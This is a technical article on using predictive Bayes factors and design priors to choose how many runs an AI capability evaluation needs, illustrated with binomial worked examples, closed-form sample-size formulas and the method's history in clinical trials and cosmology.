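# Using predictive Bayes factors to size and plan model capability evaluations

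## What an evaluation must decide and what a Bayes factor measures

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer or an outside tester gives to an AI system to learn how often the system can do something, such as exploit a software flaw or plan a laboratory procedure. Every attempt uses computing time, and some attempts need an expert to grade them, so the planner has to decide how many attempts to run. Predictive Bayes factors are one way to decide. A Bayes factor measures how strongly a set of data favours one hypothesis over another. Before the evaluation runs, a planner who has some idea of how capable the system is, and a model of how scores arise, can calculate how probable each value of the Bayes factor is. Statisticians developed this calculation largely for clinical trials, and cosmologists and psychologists have their own versions. No published capability evaluation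 appears to have been sized this way.

The size of an evaluation matters most when a deployment decision depends on the result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds above which the developer must add safeguards. A developer who wants to release a system without those safeguards can argue that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, using evaluations to show that it stays below the thresholds. The paper calls this an inability argument. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer therefore needs positive evidence that the capability is low, which an evaluation too small to have found the capability does not provide.

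### Ten runs, worked by hand

Suppose that safeguards become necessary once a system can pass a certain class of tasks 20% of the time. Each task in the evaluation is an item, each attempt at an item is a run, and the chance that the system passes a run is its success probability, *p*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H0 be the hypothesis that *p* = 0.1, well below the 20% threshold, and let H1 be the hypothesis that *p* = 0.3, well above it. The developer carries out ten runs, one on each of ten items.

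If the runs are independent and share the same *p*, the number of passes *k* has the binomial probability

$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{10}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

This formula is the likelihood, the assumed probability of each possible result given the success probability. Four passes have probability 0.0112 if *p* is 0.1 and 0.200 if *p* is 0.3. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, BF10 = 0.200 / 0.0112 = 17.9. The binomial coefficients cancel, so it also equals 3⁴ × (7/9)⁶. Values above 1 favour H1 and values below 1 favour H0.

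| Passes in 10 runs | Probability if *p* = 0.1 | Probability if *p* = 0.3 | BF10 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0.028 | 0.08 | strong evidence for H0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.121 | 0.31 | inconclusive |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.233 | 1.2 | inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 4.6 | inconclusive |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.200 | 17.9 | strong evidence for H1 |
| 5 or more | 0.002 | 0.150 | 69 or more | strong evidence for H1 |

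The readings follow a rule of thumb that *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) takes from earlier work. A Bayes factor of at least 10 in either direction is strong evidence, and anything between 1/10 and 10 is inconclusive. A developer can also get misleading evidence, which is strong evidence for the false hypothesis. For example, a system with *p* = 0.1 will occasionally pass four runs out of ten by luck.

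A Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds of the hypotheses, so it can't determine on its own what to conclude about the system. After four passes, a reader who thought H0 and H1 equally likely should put about 95% on H1, while one who initially put 5% on H1 should end near 49%. The Bayes factor also leaves out the consequences of a wrong decision. Stefan and colleagues point out that a complete Bayesian decision would need those too, and that cut-offs such as 10 only set how much evidence is enough.

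### The analysis prior and the design prior

Nobody believes that a success probability is exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.3. A hypothesis can cover a range of values, and it then needs a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each value of *p* is if the hypothesis is true. The probability of the data *D* under such a hypothesis is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood:

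$$P(D \mid H_1) = \int P(D \mid p)\, \pi(p \mid H_1)\, dp.$$

Suppose H1 now spreads *p* evenly between 0.2 and 1. The marginal likelihood of four passes drops to 0.108, from 0.200 under the point hypothesis, because much of the prior sits on values like 0.8, at which so few passes would be unlikely. The Bayes factor falls from 17.9 to 9.7, so the same ten runs go from strong evidence to inconclusive. With zero passes, the Bayes factor falls from 0.08 to 0.03, which strengthens the evidence against H1. The prior used to compute the Bayes factor, called the analysis prior, is therefore part of each hypothesis.

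Planning needs another distribution over *p*, the design prior, which represents the planner's own view of the system and is used only to predict what data the evaluation will produce. For example, if experience with an earlier model has convinced the planner that *p* is very close to 0.2, then under the earlier point hypotheses, ten runs have an 11% chance of strong evidence for H0, a 12% chance of strong evidence for H1 and a 77% chance of an inconclusive result. The design prior changes how likely the planner thinks each result in the table above is, but not the table's entries.

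Mistakes in the two priors also have different consequences. A bad design prior leads the developer to plan too many runs or too few, but the Bayes factor computed from those runs is still correct for the stated hypotheses. A bad analysis prior changes the published Bayes factor. Pawel and Held (2024) note in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* that researchers often use their field's conventional default as the analysis prior, while the design prior should represent what is known and uncertain at the planning stage.

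Stefan and colleagues report that some researchers find the distinction between design and analysis priors artificial, since both describe beliefs about the same quantity, and they show that one well-informed distribution can serve as both. Using a single prior seems reasonable for a laboratory that plans and judges its own experiment. But a developer typically writes a safety case and an independent reviewer judges it, and the two have no reason to share a view of *p*. The reviewer has to accept the analysis prior but not the developer's design prior.

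### How evaluations get their size now

Many evaluations set their number of cases by convenience. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, last revised in October 2026) describes current practice. According to the primer, the number of cases should depend on the question and on how much results vary, but the supply of cases, time and funding also limit it, and a study that compares systems should ideally set the number in advance with a power calculation. The primer covers alternatives to frequentist statistics in one sentence.

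Recruitment limited the sample size in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which had 47 volunteers each rate 620 answers and reports that it could recruit no more on those terms. It also reports power above 99%, but for the effect it had already observed, a practice that Card, Henderson and colleagues advise against in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). Sample sizes set by habit can be even less adequate. Audits of which brands a chatbot recommends have often repeated each query five times. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) puts the power of five repeats at 0.15 to 0.19 for a large effect in a single combination of model and question, using a common rank test.

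A planner can also choose the number of items that gives a confidence interval of a desired width. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to report a standard error with every score. For pass-or-fail scores with mean *s* over *n* independent items, that error is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A planner who expects *p* to be near 0.2 and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points therefore needs 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 246 items. This determines how precisely the evaluation will measure *p*, but whether that precision is enough for the decision depends on the value of *p*: an interval of five points either way is more precise than the developer needs if the system passes 60% of the time, and not precise enough if it passes 18%.

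The recommended method is to calculate frequentist power, the probability that a significance test will detect a real effect of a stated size. Card and colleagues estimate it by simulating many data sets with the assumed effect and calculating the share that give a significant result. They found that underpowered comparisons were common in language research. On one popular test set of 1,725 items, a new model had to improve accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points for a comparison to have 80% power, but papers claimed an average improvement of about 0.6 points.

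Miller, who complains that the literature on evaluations has largely ignored what other sciences know about planning experiments, gives a formula for comparing models A and B on the same questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, σ² is the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question, and *K* is the number of answers sampled per question. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two *z* terms are 1.96 and 0.84. With δ = 0.03, ω² = 1/9 and no answer noise, Miller gets 969 questions. This rises to about 3,900 with one sampled answer per question and the noise of 1/6 per model that Miller assumes elsewhere. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared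 Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach from two models to many.

Researchers use such calculations, though loosely. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a required sample of 796 observations per condition. It adds that this figure assumes independent observations, while the final analysis used repeated measurements and did not assume independence.

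### What the predictive Bayes factor adds

With ten runs, a one-sided test of *p* = 0.1 at the 5% level rejects that value after four or more passes, so its power against *p* = 0.3 is 0.35. In the other 65% of cases the result is "not significant", whether there were zero passes, where the Bayes factor is 0.08, or three, where it is 4.6. A developer who hopes to show inability needs to tell those results apart. A frequentist can do this by planning a second test that takes *p* = 0.3 as the value to reject. The predictive Bayes factor handles both directions in one calculation. If the hypotheses are given even odds, the table's columns imply that the ten runs have a 35% chance of producing strong evidence for the true hypothesis, a 2% chance of producing misleading evidence and a 63% chance of being inconclusive. Given those chances, the developer should either plan more runs or not run the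 evaluation.

Evaluators already reason informally about that last probability. The preregistered studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) include one comparison with a planned power of 0.19 after adjustment. The paper describes some results as "expected to be inconclusive" and explains that this expectation was based on rough power figures, without a decision rule. A predictive Bayes factor would have quantified that probability.

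Planning with Bayes factors still requires a guess about the effect size. Stefan and colleagues criticise power analysis for relying on an effect size guessed in advance, often from inflated published results. A design prior is also a guess, but it includes the uncertainty about the effect. Card and colleagues propose a similar remedy within frequentist planning. They fitted a regression to past claims of improvement to get what they call a prior on the likely effect, and they recommend computing power over a range of values. Pawel and Held's case for planning with Bayes factors depends on the planned analysis, because the sample size calculation should match it. A developer who will report a *p*-value should therefore plan for a *p*-value.

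The methods can give different sample sizes for the same problem. In an example from *Bayesian sample size calculations for hypothesis testing* (Weiss, 1997), a treatment either has no effect or has one drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 5. Weiss gets 50 observations from the power formula, 24 from a target for interval width and about 66 from the Bayes factor. The 24 looks like a slip, as the article's own formula gives 72 for the stated width. The 66 is based on a weak threshold, which counts any Bayes factor above roughly 1.4 in favour of an effect as a finding. Weiss gave up a stricter rule because it required odds of about 150 to 1 for *no* effect, which could not be reached without over 10,000 observations.

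### Where the idea comes from

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's information theory to measure how much someone with a given prior can learn from an experiment. The aim was to gain knowledge about the world, not to make a decision. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, later tied such measures to Bayes factors by arguing that the information in an experiment is equivalent to the variability of its likelihood ratios. An experiment therefore provides almost no information if its likelihood ratio will be close to 1 whatever the outcome.

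Weiss extended this to sample size. Before the data are collected, the Bayes factor is random, so one can plot its distribution under each hypothesis and see the two curves separate as the sample grows. Weiss closed by remarking that the prior that generates the data might differ from the one used in the analysis. The first is called the "design prior", a term Pawel and Held credit to O'Hagan and Stevens (2001), in *Bayesian Assessment of Sample Size for Clinical Trials of Cost-Effectiveness*, and to later work by O'Hagan. De Santis (2004), in *Statistical evidence and sample size determination for Bayesian hypothesis testing*, then proposed explicitly to choose the sample size that maximises the probability of substantial evidence for the true hypothesis. This is the same as minimising the combined probability of misleading and weak evidence.

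In cosmology, Trotta's *Forecasting the Bayes factor of a future observation* (2007) used this calculation to predict what the Planck satellite would reveal about the spectral index, a number that describes how density fluctuations in the early universe vary with scale. Existing data gave odds of about 17 to 1 against the simplest value, 1. Trotta forecast a 93% chance that Planck would raise those odds beyond about 150 to 1, and a 6% chance that it would favour the value 1. Trotta warned that the forecast was reliable only if the new measurements brought no major systematic shift. *Dark energy model selection with current and future data* (2014) reports that the method proved useful in predicting Planck's outcome.

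*Bayes factor design analysis* (Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers, 2018) presented the approach to psychologists as a simulation procedure, for experiments that have a fixed size or stop when the evidence is strong enough. Psychologists still use it under that name, and *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* recently applied it to choice experiments.

The literature has no standard terminology. Trotta uses the term "predictive posterior odds distribution", though an earlier version of the same paper used "expected posterior odds". *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) refers to the "prior predictive distribution" of the Bayes factor. Weiss calls the chance of passing a chosen cut-off "marginal power", while Pawel and Held call it "predictive power". The threshold for "strong" evidence also varies, with Trotta reserving the word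 for Bayes factors beyond about 150 and Stefan and colleagues setting the boundary at about 10.

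## Mathematical results: the distribution of the Bayes factor before the data exist

The table in the previous section lists the Bayes factor that each possible result of ten runs would give. To plan an evaluation, one builds the same table for many numbers of runs and picks the smallest number that is sufficient.

1. State H0 and H1 and give each an analysis prior. Fix the cut-offs for strong evidence, here 10 and 1/10, and set targets, such as an 80% chance of strong evidence for whichever hypothesis is true.
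2. Choose a design prior for the success probability *p*.
3. Pick a number of runs, *n*.
4. List every result the evaluation could produce. With pass-or-fail scores there are only *n* + 1 of them, from zero passes to *n*. If there are too many to list, simulate instead: draw a value of *p* from the design prior, draw a data set given that value, and repeat thousands of times.
5. Compute the Bayes factor of each result, using the analysis priors.
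6. Add up the probabilities, under the design prior, of the results with a Bayes factor of at least 10, of those with at most 1/10, and of the rest.
7. If these chances miss the targets, raise *n* and go back to step 4.

Writing π*d* for the design prior and *k* for the number of passes, the first of the three sums in step 6 is

$$P(\mathrm{BF}_{10} \ge 10) = \sum_{k:\ \mathrm{BF}_{10}(k)\,\ge\,10}\ \int P(k \mid p)\,\pi_d(p)\,dp.$$

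A planner usually does step 6 twice, once with a design prior under which H0 is true and once with one under which H1 is true. A single sum would mix correct and misleading evidence, because a result that favors H1 is correct evidence if H1 is true and misleading evidence if H0 is true.

### From twenty runs to forty-two

Take again H0: *p* = 0.1 and H1: *p* = 0.3. For *k* passes in *n* runs,

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(k) = 3^{k}\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{n-k}.$$

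Every pass triples the Bayes factor and every failure multiplies it by 7/9. Strong evidence for H1 (a Bayes factor of at least 10) therefore needs at least 0.186*n* + 1.71 passes in *n* runs, and strong evidence for H0 (at most 1/10) needs at most 0.186*n* − 1.71. The inconclusive band between them is about 3.4 passes wide whatever *n* is. The expected number of passes is 0.1*n* under H0 and 0.3*n* under H1, so the gap between the two grows by one pass for every five runs. The chance spread around each grows only with the square root of *n*, so as *n* increases, the likely pass counts under the two hypotheses eventually fall on opposite sides of the band.

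| Runs | Strong evidence for H1 | Chance if *p* = 0.3 | Chance if *p* = 0.1 (misleading) | Strong evidence for H0 | Chance if *p* = 0.1 | Chance if *p* = 0.3 (misleading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more passes | 35.0% | 1.3% | 0 passes | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 58.4% | 1.1% | 2 or fewer | 67.7% | 3.5% |
| 37 | 9 or more | 82.4% | 0.9% | 5 or fewer | 84.0% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 10 or more | 80.4% | 0.5% | 5 or fewer | 79.4% | 0.9% |
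| 42 | 10 or more | 85.2% | 0.7% | 6 or fewer | 87.9% | 1.5% |

If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the chance of strong evidence for the true one is 35% with ten runs and 63% with twenty. The chance of misleading evidence stays near 2%. With forty runs, the chance of strong evidence for the true hypothesis is about 80% whichever one is true, and misleading evidence becomes rare.

A planner who stops at the first size in the table where both chances are at least 80% will choose 37 runs. But 40 runs miss that target, because the pass mark for H1 has risen to ten while the mark for H0 is still five. Passes come in whole numbers, so the chances zigzag upward as runs are added. Kelter and Pawel (2025), in *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors in the Binomial Setting*, describe a safeguard in their software, which accepts a size only if the chance stays on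 the right side of the target for at least ten further observations. Here, that rule rejects 37 and gives 42.

These chances are for *p* equal to exactly 0.1 or 0.3. For a system with *p* = 0.2, the chance of an inconclusive result is 77% at ten runs, 60% at twenty and still 57% at forty. If a planner's design prior is concentrated near the 20% threshold, doubling the evaluation from twenty runs to forty therefore reduces the chance of an inconclusive result only slightly.

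### When H1 covers a range

A more realistic H1 spreads *p* over a range of values. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it carries roughly as much information as *a* + *b* earlier runs, *a* of them passes. Averaging the binomial likelihood over a Beta prior gives the beta-binomial distribution,

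$$P(k \mid H_1) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{\mathrm{B}(a+k,\ b+n-k)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)},$$

where B is the beta function. Against a point H0 at *p*₀ the binomial coefficients cancel again and

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(k) = \frac{\mathrm{B}(a+k,\ b+n-k)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)\ p_0^{\,k}\,(1-p_0)^{\,n-k}}.$$

Changing H1 to Beta(3, 7) keeps the mean at 0.3 but allows values of *p* from a few percent to well over a half. The third column below gives the results for twenty runs under this H1. The last column uses the H1 of the previous section, which spreads *p* evenly from 0.2 to 1.

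| Passes in 20 runs | BF10, H1: *p* = 0.3 | BF10, H1: Beta(3, 7) | BF10, H1: even from 0.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.28 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 83 | 49 | 29 |

Under Beta(3, 7) the pass mark for H1 is still six, and the chance of reaching it if H1 is true falls only from 58% to 52%. However, twenty runs can no longer produce strong evidence for H0, because even a system that fails all of them yields odds of just over 5 to 1 for H0. Beta(3, 7) gives some weight to values near 0.1 and below, and those values predict a run of failures as well as H0 does. Forty runs are not enough either. The evaluation needs 93 runs before any result counts as strong evidence for H0, and at that size only a result of exactly eight passes qualifies.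 A system with *p* = 0.1 needs roughly 500 runs, by a large-sample approximation, to have an 80% chance of producing such evidence.

This H1 is a poor choice for a developer who wants to argue inability, because no result from an evaluation of practical size could support the argument. Cutting H1 off at the threshold fixes this. The hypothesis that the system is dangerous should not include values of *p* at which nobody would call it dangerous. In the last column, two passes or fewer are again strong evidence for H0, and a system with *p* = 0.1 has a 68% chance of that result. For normally distributed estimates, *Using the bfpwr package* (Pawel, 2024) describes another fix, a "normal moment" prior. Its density falls to zero at the value stated by H0, so evidence for a true H0 builds up faster.

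For a Beta prior that covers only the values between *l* and *u*, the marginal likelihood gains a correction on the top and the bottom:

$$P(k \mid H) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{\mathrm{B}(a+k,\,b+n-k)\,\left[I_u(a+k,\,b+n-k)-I_l(a+k,\,b+n-k)\right]}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)\,\left[I_u(a,b)-I_l(a,b)\right]}.$$

Here *I*ₓ(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a Beta(*a*, *b*) variable lies below *x*. Kelter and Pawel derive this formula, though their preprint has *a* + *b* where the first argument in the numerator should be *a* plus the number of passes. The formula allows both hypotheses to be ranges. If H0 is *p* ≤ *p*₀ and H1 is *p* > *p*₀, and the two priors are the parts of a single Beta distribution on either side of *p*₀, each rescaled to integrate to 1, then the Bayes factor for H1 over H0 is the posterior odds that *p* exceeds *p*₀ divided by the prior odds.

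### Solving for the pass mark

Kelter and Pawel wrote for early clinical trials in which each patient either responds to a drug or doesn't, but the same mathematics applies to runs that pass or fail. For a given *n*, their method treats the number of successes as continuous and uses a numerical solver to find the point where the Bayes factor equals the cut-off. Every whole number beyond that point is strong evidence, so the planner only has to add up the predictive probabilities of those numbers and repeat for the next *n*, and the whole computation takes almost no time.

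Kelter and Pawel's main example has the same threshold as the one used here. The standard treatment works for about 20% of lung cancer patients, so H0 is *p* ≤ 0.2 and H1 is *p* > 0.2, with flat priors on each side for both analysis and design. The trial needs 110 patients for a 90% chance of strong evidence for H1 if H1 is true, and 245 for a 90% chance of strong evidence for H0 if H0 is true. A developer with a 20% capability threshold who accepts the same priors would need the same numbers of independent runs, with the larger number needed for inability, the conclusion the developer wants. Kelter and Pawel judged both figures too large for an early trial and lowered the cut-off to 3, which reduces them to 61 and 60. This change also raises the chance of a false alarm, a Bayes factor that passes the cut-off for H1 when *p* is exactly 0.2, from 2.5% to 8.8%.

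They also varied the design prior, giving it an increasingly concentrated peak at 0.4, the hoped-for response rate. The required number of patients rose from 110 with the flat prior to 196 with a prior worth about five earlier patients. It then fell to 73 for a prior worth 62 patients and about 53 when nearly all the weight was on 0.4. The flat prior gives a great deal of weight to values such as 0.8, which are easy to detect in a small trial. A mild peak at 0.4 removes those easy cases but keeps many values just above 0.2, which are hard to detect. "Uninformative" design priors can therefore be quite optimistic, and a planner who uses one for a dangerous capability is in effect assuming that the system is either harmless or obviously capable.

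Kelter and Pawel argue against simulation because planners forget its error. If the true chance of strong evidence is *P*, an estimate from *N* simulated data sets has a standard error of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). In the example above, forty runs have a 79.4% chance of strong evidence for a true H0, just short of 80%. With 1,000 simulated evaluations, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, twice the shortfall, so the planner could easily conclude that forty runs are enough. With 10,000 it is 0.4 points, still too large to show clearly whether the chance is below 80%. Tutorials often recommend a fixed number such as 10,000. Kelter and Pawel object that this may be too few for one problem and more than another needs, and that every simulated figure should come with its standard error. For pass-or-fail runs with a single success probability, a planner has no reason to simulate, since the exact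 sum has only *n* + 1 terms.

Simulation remains the usual way to handle more complicated designs. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) describes its use for studies that stop as soon as the Bayes factor is large enough, and notes that few researchers have adopted such designs. It cites a systematic review that found fully Bayesian methods for setting the sample size are still rare in randomised trials.

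### Formulas for larger evaluations

When *n* is large, Pawel and Held replace the enumeration with formulas. They assume that the evaluation produces an estimate θ̂ of some quantity θ, such as a success rate or a difference between two systems, and that θ̂ is normally distributed around θ with variance σ²/*n*. H0 puts θ at θ₀. H1 gives θ a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Turned round to favour H1, their Bayes factor is

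$$\mathrm{BF}_{10} = \left(1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1/2} \exp\left\{\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2}{\sigma^2/n}-\frac{(\hat\theta-\mu)^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\right]\right\}.$$

The bracket compares the estimate's distance from θ₀ with its distance from μ. The factor in front penalises H1 for a wide prior.

Let the design prior be normal too, with mean μ*d* and standard deviation τ*d*. If H1 is a single point (τ = 0) above θ₀, the chance that the Bayes factor reaches a cut-off *c* is

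$$P(\mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_d-\frac{\theta_0+\mu}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\ln c}{n(\mu-\theta_0)}}{\sqrt{\tau_d^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the planner also takes μ to be the true value, this can be solved for the sample size:

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+2\ln c}\right)^2}{(\mu-\theta_0)^2}.$$

Here *z* is the normal quantile for the desired chance of strong evidence, which is 0.84 for 80%. The formula resembles the frequentist sample-size formula, with the strength of evidence ln *c* in place of the false-positive rate. It is symmetric in θ₀ and μ, so the same *n* gives the same chance of strong evidence for H0 when H0 is true.

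The formula takes a single variance, but in the main example a run has variance 0.09 if *p* = 0.1 and 0.21 if *p* = 0.3. With *c* = 10, the first gives 23 runs and the second gives 52. Putting the success rate on the arcsine square-root scale, where the variance is close to 1/4 whatever *p* is, gives 38. The exact calculation gave 37, with the zigzag settling at 42. The approximation is good enough to decide between 40 runs and 400, and for a few dozen runs the exact sum takes no extra work.

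When H1 is a normal distribution rather than a point, the estimate can be strong evidence for H1 on either side of θ₀, and the chance has two parts:

$$P(\mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c) = \Phi(-\sqrt{X}-M)+\Phi(-\sqrt{X}+M),$$

$$M=\frac{\mu_d-\theta_0+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}(\mu-\theta_0)}{\sqrt{\tau_d^2+\sigma^2/n}},$$

$$X=\left[\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+\frac{(\mu-\theta_0)^2}{\tau^2}+2\ln c\right]\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau_d^2+\sigma^2}.$$

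This equation has no general closed-form solution for *n*, so software has to search for *n* numerically. Pawel and Held found a closed-form solution for the special case where both priors are centred on θ₀ and equally wide, but they consider that case unrealistic because researchers designing a study usually expect an effect.

Uncertainty about the effect greatly increases the sample size needed to reach high targets. In Pawel and Held's tables, a point H1 one standard deviation away from H0 needs 20 observations per group for an 80% chance of strong evidence and 38 for a 95% chance. When both priors are instead centred on H0, with a variance equal to that of one observation, going from 80% to 95% raises the number from 150 to 3,226. Almost all the extra observations are needed for effects so small that they are hard to distinguish from zero. Pawel gives another example, a comparison of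 two groups in which the prior under H1 has a mean difference of about 0.3 standard deviations but is very wide. In this example, 500 observations per group give an 85% chance of strong evidence for H1. Reaching 90% takes 1,293, and a 90% chance of strong evidence for a true H0 takes 2,729. Because the required sample size can rise so steeply, 80% is often a sensible target.

### Why more runs may not help

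With a fixed true effect, a large enough study will almost certainly find it. Pawel and Held show that this fails when H1 is a point and the design prior is uncertain. As *n* grows, the terms in σ²/*n* vanish from the formula for a point H1 and leave

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu_d-\theta_0-\mu}{2\tau_d}\right),$$

which is below 1 however large the study becomes. In their figure H0 is an effect of 0, H1 is an effect of 0.3, and the design prior is centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of strong evidence for H1 then never exceeds 77.3%.

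With unlimited data, the Bayes factor favours whichever hypothesised effect, 0 or 0.3, is nearer to the true effect. The midpoint is 0.15, and the design prior puts 77.3% of its weight above that, so the probability of strong evidence for H1 is capped at 77.3%. In the other 22.7% of cases, the study ends with overwhelming evidence for H0, even if the true effect is, for example, 0.1 and neither hypothesis is correct. The cap therefore doesn't limit the probability of getting strong evidence for one hypothesis or the other.

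For success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the dividing line is 0.186, the slope of the pass marks. A planner who thinks that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 therefore has at most a 63% chance of strong evidence for H1, whatever the budget. Some of that evidence would be misleading, because a system with *p* = 0.2 would in the long run yield strong evidence for 0.3 over 0.1. More runs can't fix either problem, because both come from the hypotheses, so a planner who meets such a cap should restate them. If H1 instead allows every value other than θ₀, with a normal prior, Pawel and Held prove that the chance of strong evidence for H1 rises to 1 for any normal design prior that isn't concentrated on θ₀ itself, although the rise is slow.

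Well below the cap, the same uncertainty increases the required sample size. Pawel and Held recalculated the sample size for a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in dementia. The investigators had hoped for a six-point improvement on an agitation scale, for which the frequentist formula gave 99 patients per group. An 80% chance of a Bayes factor of 10 requires 124 per group if the planner is certain of the six-point improvement, and 195 if the design prior has a standard deviation of two points. The data the trial collected favour no effect over a six-point effect by only 2.7 to 1.

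### Averaging over both hypotheses and present uncertainty

The chances so far mostly assume that one hypothesis is true and ask for the probability of seeing it. Someone who has to pay for the evaluation wants the overall chance of each outcome, given everything known now. Trotta provides this under the name of the predictive posterior odds distribution, the tool behind the Planck forecast. Write *d* for the data already in hand and *D* for the data to come. Then

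$$P(D\mid d)=\sum_{i=0}^{1}P(H_i\mid d)\int P(D\mid \theta,H_i)\,P(\theta\mid d,H_i)\,d\theta.$$

From left to right, the formula weights each hypothesis by its current probability, draws a value of the unknown quantity from its posterior distribution under that hypothesis given the existing data, and then draws new data *D*. Every possible *D* has a Bayes factor, so the distribution of *D* gives the distribution of the Bayes factor. Trotta's method builds the design prior from earlier results instead of a guess.

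An early version of the paper used only the H1 term of the sum, and Trotta credits another cosmologist, Andrew Liddle, with pointing out the omission. The missing term matters because H0 might be true, and a true H0 sometimes produces misleading data.

A small example shows how much the averaging can change a plan. Let H0 be *p* = 0.1 and H1 be Beta(3, 7), and suppose that a pilot of ten runs has produced two passes. The pilot's Bayes factor is almost 1, so hypotheses that began at even odds remain at about even odds. But the pilot has changed what H1 predicts, because the distribution of *p* under H1 is now Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 0.25. The planner considers twenty new runs, which will be analysed on their own with the original analysis priors, so six or more passes would be strong evidence for H1. Before the pilot, the chance of strong evidence under H1 was 52%. After it, the chance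 is 39% under H1 and 1% under H0, which averages to 20% over both hypotheses. No result of twenty runs can be strong evidence for H0, so the chance of an inconclusive evaluation is 80%.

Trotta also worked out the case in which everything is normally distributed and H1 is centred on H0. Let *e* be the standard error of the new data divided by the standard deviation of H1's prior. The largest possible Bayes factor in favour of H0 is √(1 + 1/*e*²), reached when the new estimate falls exactly on H0. Trotta's printed formula has a stray 2π, so it gives a maximum of 20 to 1 in the cosmological example instead of 50 to 1, though this hardly affects the forecast. Because *e* shrinks with the square root of *n*, quadrupling the number of runs at most doubles the maximum. This slow growth is why Weiss could not demand strong evidence for a null effect, and why the Beta(3, 7) prior gave H0 no support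 at forty runs.

Trotta's shortcut relies on a normal likelihood for the future data, and it becomes less accurate when the new estimate is many standard errors from H0. Trotta therefore reports the forecast only as probabilities for a few broad bands of evidence. This is also good practice for evaluations, because a planner needs to know the chance that the Bayes factor will exceed 10 but doesn't need to distinguish 10,000 from 20,000.

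Some evaluations have no usable formula for the likelihood, for example if a system learns from one run to the next or a panel of graders disagrees in complicated ways. If evaluators can still simulate the process, they can train a neural network to estimate the Bayes factor from the simulations. In *Fully Bayesian Forecasts with Neural Bayes Ratio Estimation*, Gessey-Jones and Handley simulate labelled data under both hypotheses and train a network to tell which hypothesis each data set came from. They choose the training objective so that the network's output can be converted into the Bayes factor. They then check the network on fresh simulations, where about 70% of the data sets to which it gives a 70% probability of H1 should have come from H1. Once trained, the network can evaluate thousands of simulated data sets quickly. Gessey-Jones and Handley used this method to estimate a 46% chance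 that a radio experiment would detect a faint signal from the early universe. The calculation took 5.5 hours on a graphics processor, and they estimate that the conventional method would have needed 45 million processor hours. The network learns the simulator's likelihood, including any errors in it.

### Two identities that hold at any sample size

Two short results limit how often a Bayes factor can mislead. The first is that the mean of BF10 is 1 if H0 is true. Summing over all possible data sets *D*,

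$$E[\mathrm{BF}_{10}\mid H_0]=\sum_D P(D\mid H_0)\,\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_0)}=\sum_D P(D\mid H_1)=1.$$

If H1 allows some results that H0 rules out, the sum omits them and the mean is below 1. In the main example, one can check directly that the mean is 1, since it is (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9)ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

The distribution of the Bayes factor under H0 is very lopsided, so the runs can be informative even though the mean is 1. At twenty runs the median is 0.098, which just counts as strong evidence for H0, while rare, enormous values pull the mean up. The mean is therefore useless as a planning target, and planners use the chance of passing a cut-off instead.

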